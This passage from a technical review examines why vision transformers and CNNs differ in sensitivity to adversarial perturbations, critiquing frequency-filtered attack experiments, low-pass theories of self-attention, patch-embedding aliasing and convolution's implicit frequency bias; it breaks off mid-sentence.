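| High frequencies | 0.01 | 33.4% | 3.3% |
| Low frequencies | 0.1 | 49.6% | 61.5% |

At the smallest budget, the high-frequency part of the attack lowers ViT-B/16's accuracy by about 9 percentage points and ResNeXt-50's by about 30. At a budget of 0.01, the CNN labels almost no images correctly, while the ViT still labels a third correctly. The ViTs have no such advantage when only the low frequencies of the attack remain, and at a budget of 0.1 ViT-B/16 is 12 points less accurate than ResNeXt-50. With 1,000 images, the standard error of each figure is at most about 1.6 points, so chance can't plausibly explain any of these gaps.

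Shao and colleagues concluded that ViTs are less sensitive to high-frequency perturbations than CNNs. They proposed that this is because high-frequency patterns tend to correlate spuriously with the labels, meaning that the patterns help predict labels in the training data but have little to do with the object. A network that learns fewer of these patterns gives an attacker less to exploit.

The attack budgets limit what the result can explain. Under the unfiltered attack at 0.01, almost every model in the comparison has close to zero accuracy. ViT-B/16 reaches 33.4% at that budget only after Shao and colleagues removed part of the perturbation, which a real attacker would have no reason to do. Under the unfiltered attack, the ViTs have an advantage only at budgets of a few thousandths or less. A budget of 0.1 (25.5/255) is large enough for a person to see the unfiltered perturbation.

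The choice of trained model also matters. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports 81.8% accuracy for a ViT-B/16, six points higher than the ViT-B/16 that Shao and colleagues tested. Models with the same architecture but different weights can evidently differ a good deal on ordinary images, and they may well differ under attack too.

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The paper's text gives 47.0% where its table has 47.7%, which is harmless. A more important discrepancy affects two other rows of the table of filtered attacks, for the MLP-Mixer and ConvNeXt-S, a modern CNN. Their full-pass entries match the AutoAttack results that Shao and colleagues report elsewhere, not the PGD results. If the filtered entries in those rows also come from AutoAttack, they describe a different attack from the one on ViT-B/16 and ResNeXt-50, and its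 perturbations may have a different spectrum. If only the full-pass entries come from AutoAttack, the two rows compare a filtered version of one attack with the complete version of another. In either case, these rows don't give a sound basis for ranking either model against the ViTs.

A second difficulty is that the paper's text gives 30.0% as the highest robust accuracy of any CNN under PGD, but its table gives 42.4% for ConvNeXt-S. The designers of ConvNeXt-S borrowed several features from transformers, including larger filters, a different activation function, layer normalisation and a first layer that cuts the image into patches. Shao and colleagues acknowledge in their later abstract that such designs help close the gap in robustness. A CNN can therefore gain much of the ViTs' advantage without self-attention, although the designers also trained ConvNeXt-S differently from the older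 ResNets.

### Hybrid models and Swin

Shao and colleagues also tested transformers with a different front end, the part of the network that turns pixels into tokens. This comes closer to testing what causes the difference in adversarial sensitivity, because much of the transformer stays the same while the front end changes.

ViT-B/16-Res passes the image through the early layers of a ResNet and makes tokens from the resulting grid of responses. T2T-ViT ("tokens-to-token") starts from small overlapping patches, without an ordinary convolutional front end, and merges neighbouring patches in several steps, so each final token contains information about local structure, such as an edge that crosses a patch border. Both designs were less resistant than the plain ViT to the high-frequency part of the attack. According to the 2021 abstract, such blocks can improve accuracy on ordinary images "at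 the cost of adversarial robustness".

Similarly, Shao and colleagues found that networks combining transformer and convolutional blocks were more robust when a larger proportion of their blocks were transformer blocks. Increasing the size or depth of a pure transformer did not reliably make it more robust.

The hybrids support the frequency explanation because they combine a front end better suited to fine local detail with lower resistance to high-frequency perturbations and lower robustness. But a ResNet stem also adds layers, its own normalisation and overlapping views of each pixel, any of which could affect how strongly the output responds to a small change. The models' training differs as well. T2T-ViT's designers trained it on ImageNet alone, whereas the standard ViTs in the comparison were first trained on a much larger collection. Shao and colleagues found that this extra data did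 not significantly improve robustness, which makes it a less likely explanation, but they did not retrain the hybrids and plain ViTs under one recipe. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* also lists its ResNet hybrid as a model for 384-pixel images. If Shao and colleagues used the same release, their hybrid also had a different input size from the plain ViT.

Swin-S is harder to fit into the explanation. Swin is a transformer that computes self-attention only within small windows of the image. It starts with patches four pixels wide and merges them in stages, so its grid shrinks much like a ResNet's. Under AutoAttack at 0.001, the smallest budget in the study, Swin-S kept 7.9% accuracy, against 13.2% for ResNet-50. Self-attention is therefore not enough to make a network robust, even to attacks this small.

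Shao and colleagues never ran the filtered attacks on Swin. If Swin had been as sensitive to high frequencies as a CNN, its low robustness would fit the frequency explanation, and the plain ViT's larger patches or its attention over the whole image would become the likely source of the difference. If Swin had resisted high frequencies as well as ViT-B/16 did, that resistance would not have been enough to protect it.

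Chen and colleagues later filtered attacked CIFAR-10 images for Swin-B, a larger version of Swin-S. As with ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B, a ViT with a training recipe that needs less data, the attack began to reduce accuracy at low and middle frequencies. Swin-B therefore shows the frequency pattern of a ViT, even though Swin-S was no more robust than a ResNet. This is evidence against a tight link between frequency pattern and robustness, though the two models differ in size and the two tests used different datasets and attack budgets. At Chen and colleagues' budget of 8/255, the unfiltered PGD attack also reduced the accuracy of both the standard CNNs and the transformers to 0.0%, so the two groups differed in frequency pattern but not in robustness, at least at that budget.

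### The feature maps

Shao and colleagues used feature maps, which show how strongly parts of a network respond at each position in an image, to connect the filtered attacks to what the networks had learned. They concluded that ViTs learn less low-level information, such as edges and lines, and reported that how well a model learns such features correlates highly with how it responds to perturbations of different frequencies.

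The 2021 abstract describes the missing information as "low-level", while the 2022 abstract calls it "high-frequency", which is a different property. A low-level feature is one that a network can compute from a small neighbourhood of pixels. An edge between a dark wall and a bright sky is low-level, but most of its energy lies at low frequencies, because the waves that make up a sharp step get weaker as their frequency rises. A network could therefore respond weakly to edges and still be sensitive to fine grain.

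The two kinds of network also received images of different sizes, with 224-pixel inputs for the CNNs' maps and 1792-pixel inputs for the ViTs' maps. The likely reason is that 1792 pixels make a grid of 112 by 112 patches, the same size as the output of a ResNet's first layer, so the maps have equal resolution. But the ViT then processes 12,544 tokens instead of 196, and each patch covers an eighth of its usual width in the scene. For example, vertical stripes that complete 56 cycles across the picture normally complete four cycles within a patch. In the enlarged picture, only half a cycle fits in a patch, so the network receives a gradual change in brightness instead of fine stripes, and enlarging the picture adds no new fine detail to replace them.

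These maps might therefore show few edges and lines for a ViT partly because its patches contained few of them at the scale it had learned. The maps show how the ViTs responded to enlarged images, but they are weak evidence about which frequencies the same networks use at 224 pixels.

### The size and shape of the masks

The two masks cover very unequal shares of the spectrum. The low block holds 1,024 of the 50,176 coefficients (2.0%), and the high block holds 36,864 (73.5%). The remaining 12,288 (24.5%) belong to neither block. They form two strips and represent patterns that are coarse in one direction and fine in the other. For example, both masks remove vertical stripes two pixels wide, which complete 56 cycles across the image and none down it.

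Suppose a perturbation has the same energy at every coefficient, and PGD has pushed every pixel value to the edge of a budget of 0.001. Its L2 norm is then about 0.39. Each part's norm is this total multiplied by the square root of the part's share of the energy, which gives 0.055 for the low part and 0.333 for the high part, exactly six times as large. Shao and colleagues' low-pass and high-pass results at the same budget would then compare a weak perturbation with a much stronger one.

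The difference in effect is even larger. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, again equally strong at every coefficient, and let the attacker move a small distance along g. Each coefficient raises the loss by the size of its change multiplied by its gradient. Both are the same at every coefficient, so a filtered attack raises the loss in proportion to the number of coefficients the mask keeps. A band-limited attack would use the whole budget inside the block, and its effect would grow only with the square root of that number.

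| Block | Share of coefficients | Norm, relative to the full attack | Loss increase from the filtered attack | Loss increase from a band-limited attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.0% | 14% | 2.0% | 14% |
| Neither | 24.5% | 49% | 24.5% | 49% |
| High | 73.5% | 86% | 73.5% | 86% |

The last two columns give the increase as a share of the full attack's increase. On a network with no frequency preference, filtering makes high frequencies look 36 times as damaging as low ones. A band-limited attacker would find a ratio of six, and only because the high-frequency block contains more directions to choose from. Filtering understates the damage possible with low frequencies by a factor of seven but barely affects the estimate for high frequencies.

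This calculation uses a linear approximation, which is reasonable at 0.001 and poor at 0.1, but it is enough to show that we can't tell which band a network is more sensitive to by comparing its low-pass and high-pass results. ResNeXt-50, for example, kept 59.0% accuracy against the low part of an attack at 0.01 but only 47.7% against the high part of an attack ten times smaller. This gap is not evidence that the network is more sensitive to high frequencies, because even in the flat case the high part should raise the loss 3.6 times as much as the low part, despite the smaller budget.

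Comparisons between networks under the same mask are safer, and the frequency claim depends on them. Both networks lose the same coefficients, so the unequal blocks alone cannot explain why ViT-B/16 does better than ResNeXt-50. However, the high-pass test keeps 86% of a flat perturbation's strength, so it is close to the complete attack. A network that better resists all small perturbations, whatever their frequency, would also do better in this test. The ViT's lead of about 19 points at 0.001 could therefore be little more than the general robustness gap that Shao and colleagues set out to explain.

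The result at 0.01 looks more specific to frequency. Removing the low block and the strips restored hardly any accuracy to ResNeXt-50, whereas ViT-B/16 classified a third of the images correctly. The attack on the ViT may have depended on the removed frequencies. Alternatively, the attack may have pushed the CNN far past its decision boundary and the ViT only slightly past it, in which case weakening the perturbation in any way would have restored more accuracy to the ViT. Removing a random quarter of the coefficients, spread over all frequencies, would help distinguish these explanations.

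The strips matter most in the middle of the spectrum. The high block begins at 16 cycles in each direction, so the lowest frequency it contains is about 23 cycles per side, measured along the diagonal. At 20 cycles per side, the low mask keeps about 18% of wave directions, the high mask keeps none, and the other 82% fall into the strips. At 30 cycles, the strips still take about 72%. This may affect ViTs, because in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), PGD perturbations for a standard ViT-B/16 on ImageNet had a stronger middle-frequency component than those for the two models compared with it, an adversarially trained ViT-B/16 and a classifier built on the internal representations of an image-generating model. The comparison included no CNN, and its budget of 4/255 was larger than those in Shao and colleagues' main comparison. Even so, if the ViT's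 perturbations in the filtered test had a similar spectrum, the masks may have discarded much of what made them effective.

### Filtering an attack after it has finished

Even with equal blocks, each network in this test would face a different perturbation, because PGD follows that network's own gradients. ViT-B/16's score of 49.6% in the low-pass test at 0.1 could therefore mean that it is weak against low frequencies or that the attack on it contained more of them.

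Other researchers' findings about the spectra suggest that the second possibility is not the likelier one. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* reports perturbations centred on low frequencies for ResNets and spread across the spectrum for ViTs, much as Paul and Chen found with DeepFool. If Shao and colleagues' perturbations followed this pattern, ResNeXt-50 kept more accuracy despite receiving the stronger low-frequency disturbance, and lost more despite receiving the weaker high-frequency one. Both of their main contrasts would then be conservative. But the same spectra fit poorly with the wider frequency explanation, which predicts that attacks on CNNs concentrate at high frequencies.

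Another oddity in the low-pass results is that ResNeXt-50's accuracy rose from 59.0% to 61.5% when the budget grew tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1. Sampling may account for some of this small increase, but a much larger budget should have done clearly more damage. Every perturbation that fits within 0.01 also fits within 0.1, so a competent band-limited attack could at worst reuse the smaller perturbation. An attack that is filtered afterward doesn't have this guarantee. At 0.1, PGD can fool the network early and use its remaining steps to make the error more confident, combining low and high frequencies. Once the filter removes the high frequencies, the low ones may have little effect alone. The low-pass figures at 0.1 are therefore a poor guide to what an attacker restricted to low frequencies could do to either network.

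Chen and colleagues ran an experiment of the same type in a less obvious form. They took the spectrum of an attacked image, kept its coefficients inside a circle around the lowest frequency and replaced those outside with coefficients from the clean image. Because the Fourier transform of a sum is the sum of the transforms, this gives exactly the clean image plus the low-frequency part of the perturbation:

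$$m \odot \mathcal{F}(x+\delta) + (1-m) \odot \mathcal{F}(x) = \mathcal{F}(x) + m \odot \mathcal{F}(\delta)$$

As they widened the circle, a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell gradually from its normal level to its level under the complete attack. The swap avoids the blurred images that complicate their main comparison, and moving the cut-off in small steps leaves no gap between a low and a high block of frequencies. They reported it for a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The same curve for a ViT would test Shao and colleagues' contrast more directly, although the perturbation would still come from an unrestricted attack.

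Attacks restricted to a frequency band during the search can give quite different results. *Same Answer, Different Representations* tested vision-language models and found that low-frequency PGD succeeded in 79.0% of cases and high-frequency PGD in 82.3%. The tests included no CNN, so they do not show how ViT-B/16 and ResNeXt-50 would rank. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* compares transformers with CNNs, using attacks that directly optimise the magnitude and phase of chosen frequencies.

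## Does self-attention remove high frequencies?

Filtered attacks show how a whole network responds to a frequency band, but not which part of the network produces the response. In ViTs, researchers usually attribute it to self-attention, which averages over the image and so reduces differences between tokens. Many describe self-attention as a low-pass filter for this reason and infer that ViTs discard fine detail, but most of the fine detail in an image lies inside the patches that the tokens represent.

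### Why attention averages

In each attention head, every token i has a score P for every token j. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{P_{ij}}}{\sum_{t=1}^{n} e^{P_{it}}}$$

Softmax makes the attention weights positive and makes each row sum to one. The head applies a linear map, the value weights, to every token, then replaces each token with a weighted average of all n mapped tokens. Averaging changes nothing if the mapped tokens are all equal, but otherwise every average lies strictly between the smallest and largest values, so the range shrinks.

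Suppose two tokens have values 1 and 0, and each gives weight 0.75 to itself and 0.25 to the other. The new values are 0.75 and 0.25. The mean is still 0.5, but the difference has halved. After 12 such layers, about 0.02% of the original difference remains.

A real transformer also has a skip connection, which adds the layer's input to its output. The values become 1.75 and 0.25. The mean doubles to 1, but the difference grows only to 1.5, so the ratio of the difference to the mean falls to 0.75 times its previous value. After 12 layers, about 3% of the original ratio remains.

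### What the low-pass theorem proves

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, proved a general form of this result. They split a signal z across the tokens into its mean, DC[z], and everything else, HC[z]. In their definition, a matrix A is a low-pass filter if, for every signal,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \frac{\lVert \mathrm{HC}[A^t z] \rVert_2}{\lVert \mathrm{DC}[A^t z] \rVert_2} = 0$$

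Every softmax attention matrix meets this condition, whatever its scores. The proof uses the Perron–Frobenius theorem about positive matrices. The largest eigenvalue of A is 1, with the constant signal as its eigenvector, and all the others are smaller in magnitude, so repeated multiplication shrinks everything except the constant component. In the two-token example, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5. A ViT computes a different attention matrix in each layer, but the product of these matrices is also positive with rows that sum to one, so the theorem applies to it too.

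The definition is stricter than the everyday meaning of "low-pass". It counts everything but the mean as high frequency, including a gradual change from one side of the image to the other. It also describes a limit over infinitely many applications of attention alone, and a single application can have the opposite effect. Suppose one token in a 14-by-14 grid has the value +1, another has −1 and the remaining 194 have 0. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, and tokens on white squares give nearly all their attention weight to the +1 token while those on black squares give it to the −1 token, the output is a chessboard of values near +1 and −1. The range has not grown, but the L2 norm of the non-constant part has risen from 1.4 to about 14, nearly all of it at the highest frequency the grid can represent.

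The bound that Wang, Zheng and colleagues derived for one attention head allows for such cases:

$$\lVert \mathrm{HC}[\mathrm{SA}(X)] \rVert_F \le \sqrt{\frac{n e^{2\alpha}}{e^{2\alpha}+n-1}}\; \lVert W_V \rVert_2\, \lVert \mathrm{HC}[X] \rVert_F$$

X holds the tokens, SA(X) is the head's output, α is the largest score in absolute value, and ‖W_V‖₂ is the largest factor by which the value weights can stretch a vector. The square root is at least 1. With 196 tokens and α = 2 it is about 6.5, so the bound guarantees shrinkage only if the value weights reduce every vector to less than about 15% of its length.

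Other parts of the transformer loosen the bound further. Using several heads multiplies the factor by the number of heads and by the maximum stretch of their output weights. A skip connection adds 1 to the factor, making it always greater than 1, so the bound no longer guarantees any shrinkage. A feed-forward layer (the small MLP that processes each token separately) multiplies the factor by the layer's maximum stretch.

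To check the theory, Wang, Zheng and colleagues removed components from a trained 12-layer DeiT-S without retraining it. When they removed the skip connections, the non-constant part of the signal fell exponentially with depth. They argued that high frequencies fade even in the complete network, because skip connections and feed-forward layers amplify high and low frequencies by the same factor.

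### How the learned weights can reverse the effect

Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, dispute that conclusion. They analysed a simplified transformer with a skip connection, the same attention and weights in every layer, and no layer normalisation or feed-forward layers. In the two-token example, if a single number h stands for the value and output weights, each layer multiplies the mean by 1 + h and the difference by 1 + 0.5h.

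With h = 1, this gives the earlier result, in which the relative difference shrinks to 0.75 of its size in each layer. With h = −0.5, the mean halves but the difference only falls to 0.75, so the relative difference grows by half. Dovonon and colleagues proved that, in general, tokens converge if the eigenvalues of the combined value and output weights are positive, and the differences between tokens grow relative to the mean if the eigenvalues lie between −1 and 0. The amount of smoothing therefore depends on training, because the architecture doesn't determine the sign of these eigenvalues.

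*Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which every token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. Even then, some choice of value weights, together with skip connections and layer normalisation, leaves every token unchanged. The proof uses the one-directional attention of language models, and it shows that such weights exist but not that training finds them.

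An experiment with a modified ViT also shows how much the learned weights matter. In *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, Zhang and Papyan (2026) replaced the attention matrix A in some heads with I − A, where I is the identity matrix. Tokens became more alike with depth as the number of these heads increased, even though such a head blocks the constant signal and passes on only differences. The learned weights can make a head subtract the differences instead of adding them. In the two-token example, subtracting (I − A)x halves the difference and leaves the mean unchanged.

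Replacing three of the twelve heads in each layer, which increases smoothing, raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.45% to 82.73%. Wang, Zheng and colleagues had earlier made a similar gain by countering smoothing. They split the attention matrix into a uniform average and a remainder, and scaled the remainder by a learned factor. Training amplified the remainder, and DeiT-S improved from 79.8% to 80.7%. Because both methods raised accuracy, a gain in accuracy is not good evidence that ordinary ViTs smooth too much.

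Much recent work on network design still starts from the low-pass account. *Frequency-Aware Token Reduction for Efficient Vision Transformer* (2025) uses the same split into a uniform average and a remainder, and *Frequency-Dynamic Attention Modulation for Dense Prediction* (2025) adds an inverted copy of the attention filter to recover high frequencies. *Spectral-Adaptive Modulation Networks for Visual Perception* (2025) supports the account with its own analysis, which treats image positions as connected nodes in a graph. It finds that self-attention is mainly low-pass and that convolution captures middle and high frequencies better. However, it also finds that convolutions with large kernels are low-pass, and that a key factor is the size of the window over which an operation mixes positions. This suggests that the smoothing comes at least partly from using a large window rather than from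 attention itself.

### What trained networks do to their feature maps

In *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, Park and Kim measured the effect in trained networks. They took the Fourier transform of the feature maps after each layer and compared the log amplitude at the highest frequency with that at zero frequency. In a ViT on ImageNet, attention layers almost always lowered the relative amplitude of the highest frequency, and feed-forward layers raised it. They found the same general pattern in Swin and PiT, a ViT that shrinks its token grid in stages. The convolutions in a ResNet amplified high frequencies.

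The exception was the early layers of the ViT, where attention raised the high-frequency amplitude, as convolution does. This matters for the frequency explanation because if attention removed fine detail before the rest of the network could use it, one would expect that to happen in these layers, which are closest to the pixels.

Park and Kim also found that attention reduced the variance between positions in the feature map, while feed-forward layers increased it. Overall, the variance tended to grow with depth, so the complete network was not flattening its feature maps in absolute terms. The differences between positions could still have shrunk relative to the mean.

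Dovonon and colleagues reported a related measure, the ratio of the non-constant part of the features to the constant part. A negative entry means this type of layer made the tokens more uniform.

| Type of layer | ViT-B | DeiT-B | ViT-L | DeiT3-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | −0.535 | −0.961 | +0.008 | −1.012 |
| Feed-forward | +0.061 | +0.258 | +0.624 | −0.604 |
| Layer normalisation | +0.157 | +0.338 | −0.364 | +0.811 |

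ViT-B and DeiT-B fit Park and Kim's description. In ViT-L, attention hardly changed the ratio, and in DeiT3-L, the feed-forward layers also smoothed. All four models became smoother with depth overall, but a small ViT trained on CIFAR-100 became less smooth. In a ViT-B that Zhang and Papyan trained with the DeiT-3 recipe, tokens stayed dissimilar in every layer. So attention often smooths tokens in trained ViTs, but the size of the effect varies between models, and other layers can offset it.

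CNNs smooth their features too. A ResNet ends by averaging its 7-by-7 grid of responses, which removes everything except the mean in one step. This is the most complete low-pass filtering possible under Wang, Zheng and colleagues' definition. Even if a ViT gradually smooths its tokens, the mere presence of smoothing can't explain why it responds differently from a CNN to adversarial perturbations.

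### Token frequencies and pixel frequencies

The larger problem is that all these results concern frequencies across the 14-by-14 token grid, which can represent at most seven cycles per image side, while the pixels can represent 112. A single value per token could describe only about 0.4% of a colour channel's frequency components. The rest of the information is within the token vectors, and rapid variation from pixel to pixel does not by itself cause attention to average it away.

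The patch embedding, the linear map that turns patches into tokens, determines how a pixel wave appears on the token grid. Consider a wave that completes u cycles across the image, and let w be one of the embedding's 768 filters, reduced to one dimension for simplicity. Patch p begins at pixel 16p, so the filter's output for that patch is the real part of

$$W(u)\, e^{2\pi i u p/14}, \qquad W(u) = \sum_{m=0}^{15} w(m)\, e^{2\pi i u m/224}$$

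The factor W(u) sets how strongly the filter responds. The exponential sets the pattern from token to token, and it is the same for u and u + 14, since adding 14 only adds a whole number of turns. Waves of very different frequencies therefore produce the same pattern across the tokens:

| Pixel wave, cycles per image side | Cycles within one patch | Pattern across the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | One cycle |
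| 7 | 0.5 | Alternates from token to token |
| 14 | 1 | Constant |
| 56 | 4 | Constant |
| 57 | 4.07 | One cycle |
| 63 | 4.5 | Alternates from token to token |

A wave of 56 cycles looks identical in every patch, so it adds the same vector to every token. That vector becomes part of the mean, which averaging preserves. A wave of seven cycles is coarse at the pixel scale, but it alternates between tokens as fast as possible. Attention that smooths the token grid would therefore weaken the coarse wave but not the fine one.

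For example, a row of eight pixels can be split into two patches of four, with attention averaging the patches' filter outputs using a weight of 0.75 for the patch itself and 0.25 for the other. If a fine perturbation alternates between +0.01 and −0.01 from pixel to pixel, a filter with the weights 1, −1, 1, −1 gives 0.04 for both patches, and attention leaves both values unchanged. If a coarse perturbation adds +0.01 throughout the first patch and −0.01 throughout the second, a filter that sums the four pixels gives 0.04 and −0.04, and attention halves these to 0.02 and −0.02.

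In signal processing, this folding of high frequencies into low ones is called aliasing. *Blending Anti-Aliasing into Vision Transformer* (2021) identifies dividing the image into patches as a source of aliasing in ViTs and proposes an extra module to reduce it. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) changes the patch embedding itself, so that the network computes the embedding's convolutions at every position, removes the high frequencies with a Fourier transform, and only then reduces the grid. A standard ViT lacks this filtering step, which stops fine patterns in the convolution's output from reappearing as coarse ones.

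The mismatch depends on the patch size. For CIFAR images, Park and Kim used patches two pixels wide, which divide a 32-pixel image into a 16-by-16 grid. That grid can represent frequencies up to eight cycles per side, half the image's maximum of 16, so smoothing across tokens is much closer to smoothing the image than it is on ImageNet.

Several explanations of ViT behaviour link pixel frequencies to token frequencies without justification. Bai and colleagues tentatively suggested that ViT-B did worse than ResNets on high-pass images because stacked attention acts as a low-pass filter, and they cited the theorem behind that claim. But they filtered the images by pixel frequency, whereas the theorem concerns differences between tokens.

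Bucarelli, Wani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter*, make a similar comparison for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They multiply the spectrum of the model's attention over a 12-by-16 token grid, band by band, by the pixel spectrum of a corruption such as blur or noise. The product is meant to predict how much the corruption changes the answer. They found that only 3–5% of the attention spectrum lay in the highest band, and that high-frequency corruptions changed the model's behaviour least in three of four experimental runs. But a 12-by-16 grid can hold only six cycles in one direction and eight in the other. If the bands for the attention map and the image each run up to their own maximum frequency, the highest band covers a few cycles for the attention and far more for the pixels. In that case, the product may still predict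 how much the answer changes, but it would not show that attention filters out those pixel frequencies.

### Does the patch embedding remove fine detail?

If a ViT discards high pixel frequencies early, the patch embedding is a more direct possible explanation than attention. Its filters could learn to respond weakly to fine patterns, which would make W(u) small at high u. They don't have to, since ViT-Base has as many outputs per patch as inputs. The embedding also applies the same filters to every patch, as a convolution does.

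Kitessa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, tested how much frequency information survives at different depths in CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. They took 10,000 images each from the photograph collections ImageNet and COCO, divided each image's spectrum into 12 bands, and calculated each band's share of the image's energy. They trained a linear model to predict that share from the network's internal vectors and measured the correlation between the predicted and true values on held-out images.

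The correlation, averaged over the bands, was 0.26 to 0.42 just after the patch embedding, depending on the model and dataset. It rose to 0.71 to 0.76 in the middle of the network, then fell 17% to 27% by the last layer. Kitessa and Zhao say the low early values are consistent with the patch embedding acting as a low-pass filter.

The measurement would give low values even if the embedding preserved everything. It averages the embedding's output over all patches before making the prediction. Because the embedding is linear, this is equivalent to averaging the patches first and then embedding the result. With 14-pixel patches in a 224-pixel image, the average removes every wave except those whose horizontal and vertical frequencies are both multiples of 16 cycles per image. A linear model also can't recover a wave's energy directly from a linear embedding, because flipping the wave's sign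 flips the sign of the embedding's response but leaves the energy unchanged. The later layers are nonlinear and don't have this limitation.

The mid-network result is more informative. After about half of the attention layers, the correlation was high in every band, including the finest. The linear model may have partly inferred a band's energy from the picture's content, since a photograph of grass, for example, usually has a lot of fine texture. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that attention steadily erases high pixel frequencies from the start. The later decline was also roughly uniform across the spectrum, whereas a low-pass filter would have reduced the high bands most.

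### Random noise in a frequency band

Park and Kim's most direct evidence for a link between attention and pixel frequencies is a noise test. They trained a ViT and a ResNet from scratch with the same recipe, then added random noise to the images one frequency band at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. Each band covered a tenth of the range from zero to the highest frequency, or about 11 cycles per side in a 224-pixel image. The ResNet was vulnerable to high-frequency noise, while the ViT was robust to it but vulnerable to low-frequency noise. This agrees with the results of Shao and colleagues' filtered attacks, and the test has the advantage that the noise did not depend on either network's gradients.

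Park and Kim's formula does not rescale the noise to a fixed norm after masking. If the mask is a ring and the original noise is equally strong at every frequency, the highest band contains about 19 times as many waves as the lowest, so its noise has a norm more than four times as large. The ViT would then have been more sensitive to the low-frequency noise even though that noise was weaker. This imbalance affects comparisons between bands, but not between the two networks within one band.

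Park and Kim interpret the result as evidence that attention relies on low-frequency signals and convolution on high-frequency ones. Token smoothing doesn't readily explain the result, though. With 16-pixel patches on a 224-pixel image, the token grid can represent frequencies only up to seven cycles, while the lowest noise band runs from zero to 11. After the image is cut into patches, noise from every band appears as both slow and fast patterns across the tokens, so averaging between tokens would weaken some of the noise from each band. A large difference in sensitivity between bands would have to come mostly from the patch filters or from how later layers learn to process each token's contents.

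Park and Kim acknowledge that the proof about softmax matrices does not guarantee that whole attention blocks behave as low-pass filters. Their noise test is still good evidence that the two trained networks differ in frequency sensitivity, whatever the cause.

Averaging also protects less against attacks than against random noise. If the noise in 196 tokens is independent, a uniform average reduces it by a factor of 14. An attacker can avoid this reduction by placing the same pattern in every patch, because averaging across tokens leaves a repeated pattern at full strength. With 16-pixel patches and three colour channels, there are 768 linearly independent patterns of this kind, most of them fine-grained.

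## Do small convolution filters push networks toward high frequencies?

Even if attention does not reliably remove fine detail from a ViT, convolution could still make CNNs depend on fine detail more than ViTs do. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) proposed this in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, a preprint they later extended to ViTs. Their argument concerns implicit bias. Many settings of a network's weights fit the training data equally well, and the architecture influences which one training finds.

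Ortega Caro and colleagues argue that using the same filter at every position leads training towards features made of few frequencies, and that keeping the filter small pushes those features towards high frequencies. Adversarial perturbations then become high-frequency too, because they exploit the features the network has learned.

### Convolution and sparse frequencies

The argument starts from a theorem about networks without activation functions. Such a network, however deep, computes only a weighted sum of the pixels, ⟨β, x⟩, and sorts images into two classes by the sum's sign. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, compared two such networks. One was fully connected, with a separate weight for every pair of units in neighbouring layers. The other had convolution layers with filters as wide as the whole input, followed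 by a fully connected output layer. Both can produce any β, so a difference between their final classifiers must come from training.

Gunasekar and colleagues analysed gradient descent on data that some β separates perfectly. The loss keeps falling as β grows, so β never settles, but its direction does. The fully connected network approaches the direction of the β with the smallest L2 norm that keeps every training image a fixed margin from the boundary. A convolutional network with L layers approaches a stationary point of a different problem:

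$$\min_\beta \lVert \hat\beta \rVert_{2/L} \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_n \langle \beta, x_n \rangle \ge 1 \ \text{for every training image } n$$

Here yₙ is +1 or −1 depending on the class, β̂ is the Fourier transform of β, and ‖z‖ₚ is (Σ|zₖ|ᵖ)^(1/p). With two layers, the penalty is the sum of the magnitudes of the Fourier coefficients.

The penalty arises because convolution multiplies Fourier coefficients. Each coefficient of β is a product of L numbers, one from each layer, and gradient descent implicitly favours weights with a small sum of squares. For a product of size b, that sum is smallest when the L factors are equal in size, which gives L·b^(2/L). In a two-layer network, the smallest sum is 2 for a β with coefficients (1, 0) and 2.8 for one with (0.6, 0.8), although both have length 1. With four layers, the sums are 4 and 6.7. Training therefore favours a few strong frequencies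 over many weak ones, and more so in deeper networks.

The penalty is the same whichever frequencies are strong, so a preference for one end of the spectrum has to come from the data. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so a small coefficient in β at those frequencies can change the weighted sum a lot. If the classes differ at low frequencies, the solution with the smallest penalty uses them.

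The theorem also assumes that the training loss falls to zero. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi, 2020) replaced this assumption with a condition on the starting weights, but still required data that a linear classifier can separate. The linear networks that Ortega Caro and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 reached only about 41% test accuracy and almost certainly couldn't fit all 50,000 training images. The theorem can therefore guide predictions about those experiments, but it doesn't guarantee their results.

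### What short filters change

Gunasekar and colleagues warned that filters narrower than the image could change the bias. To predict how, Ortega Caro and colleagues turned to the uncertainty principle, by which a signal confined to a few positions cannot also be confined to a few frequencies. They used a version from Ghobber and Jaming (2009), in *On uncertainty principles in the finite dimensional setting*. Let w be a filter in a row of d pixels, S a set of positions and Ω a set of frequencies. If |S||Ω| < d, then

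$$\lVert w \rVert_2 \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{1-\sqrt{|S||\Omega|/d}}\right)\left(\lVert w \rVert_{\text{outside } S} + \lVert \hat w \rVert_{\text{outside } \Omega}\right)$$

If the whole filter fits inside S, the first term in the last bracket is zero, and the inequality sets a minimum on how much of the filter's spectrum lies outside Ω. For a three-pixel filter in a row of 32 pixels, let Ω be the frequencies from 0 to 4 cycles, which take up nine coefficients. At least 7.5% of the filter's norm, or about 0.6% of its energy, must lie above 4 cycles. For a four-pixel filter and the same Ω, |S||Ω| is 36, which is more than 32, so the inequality gives no minimum.

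Real short filters usually exceed this minimum by a wide margin, but they can do so while favouring either end of the spectrum:

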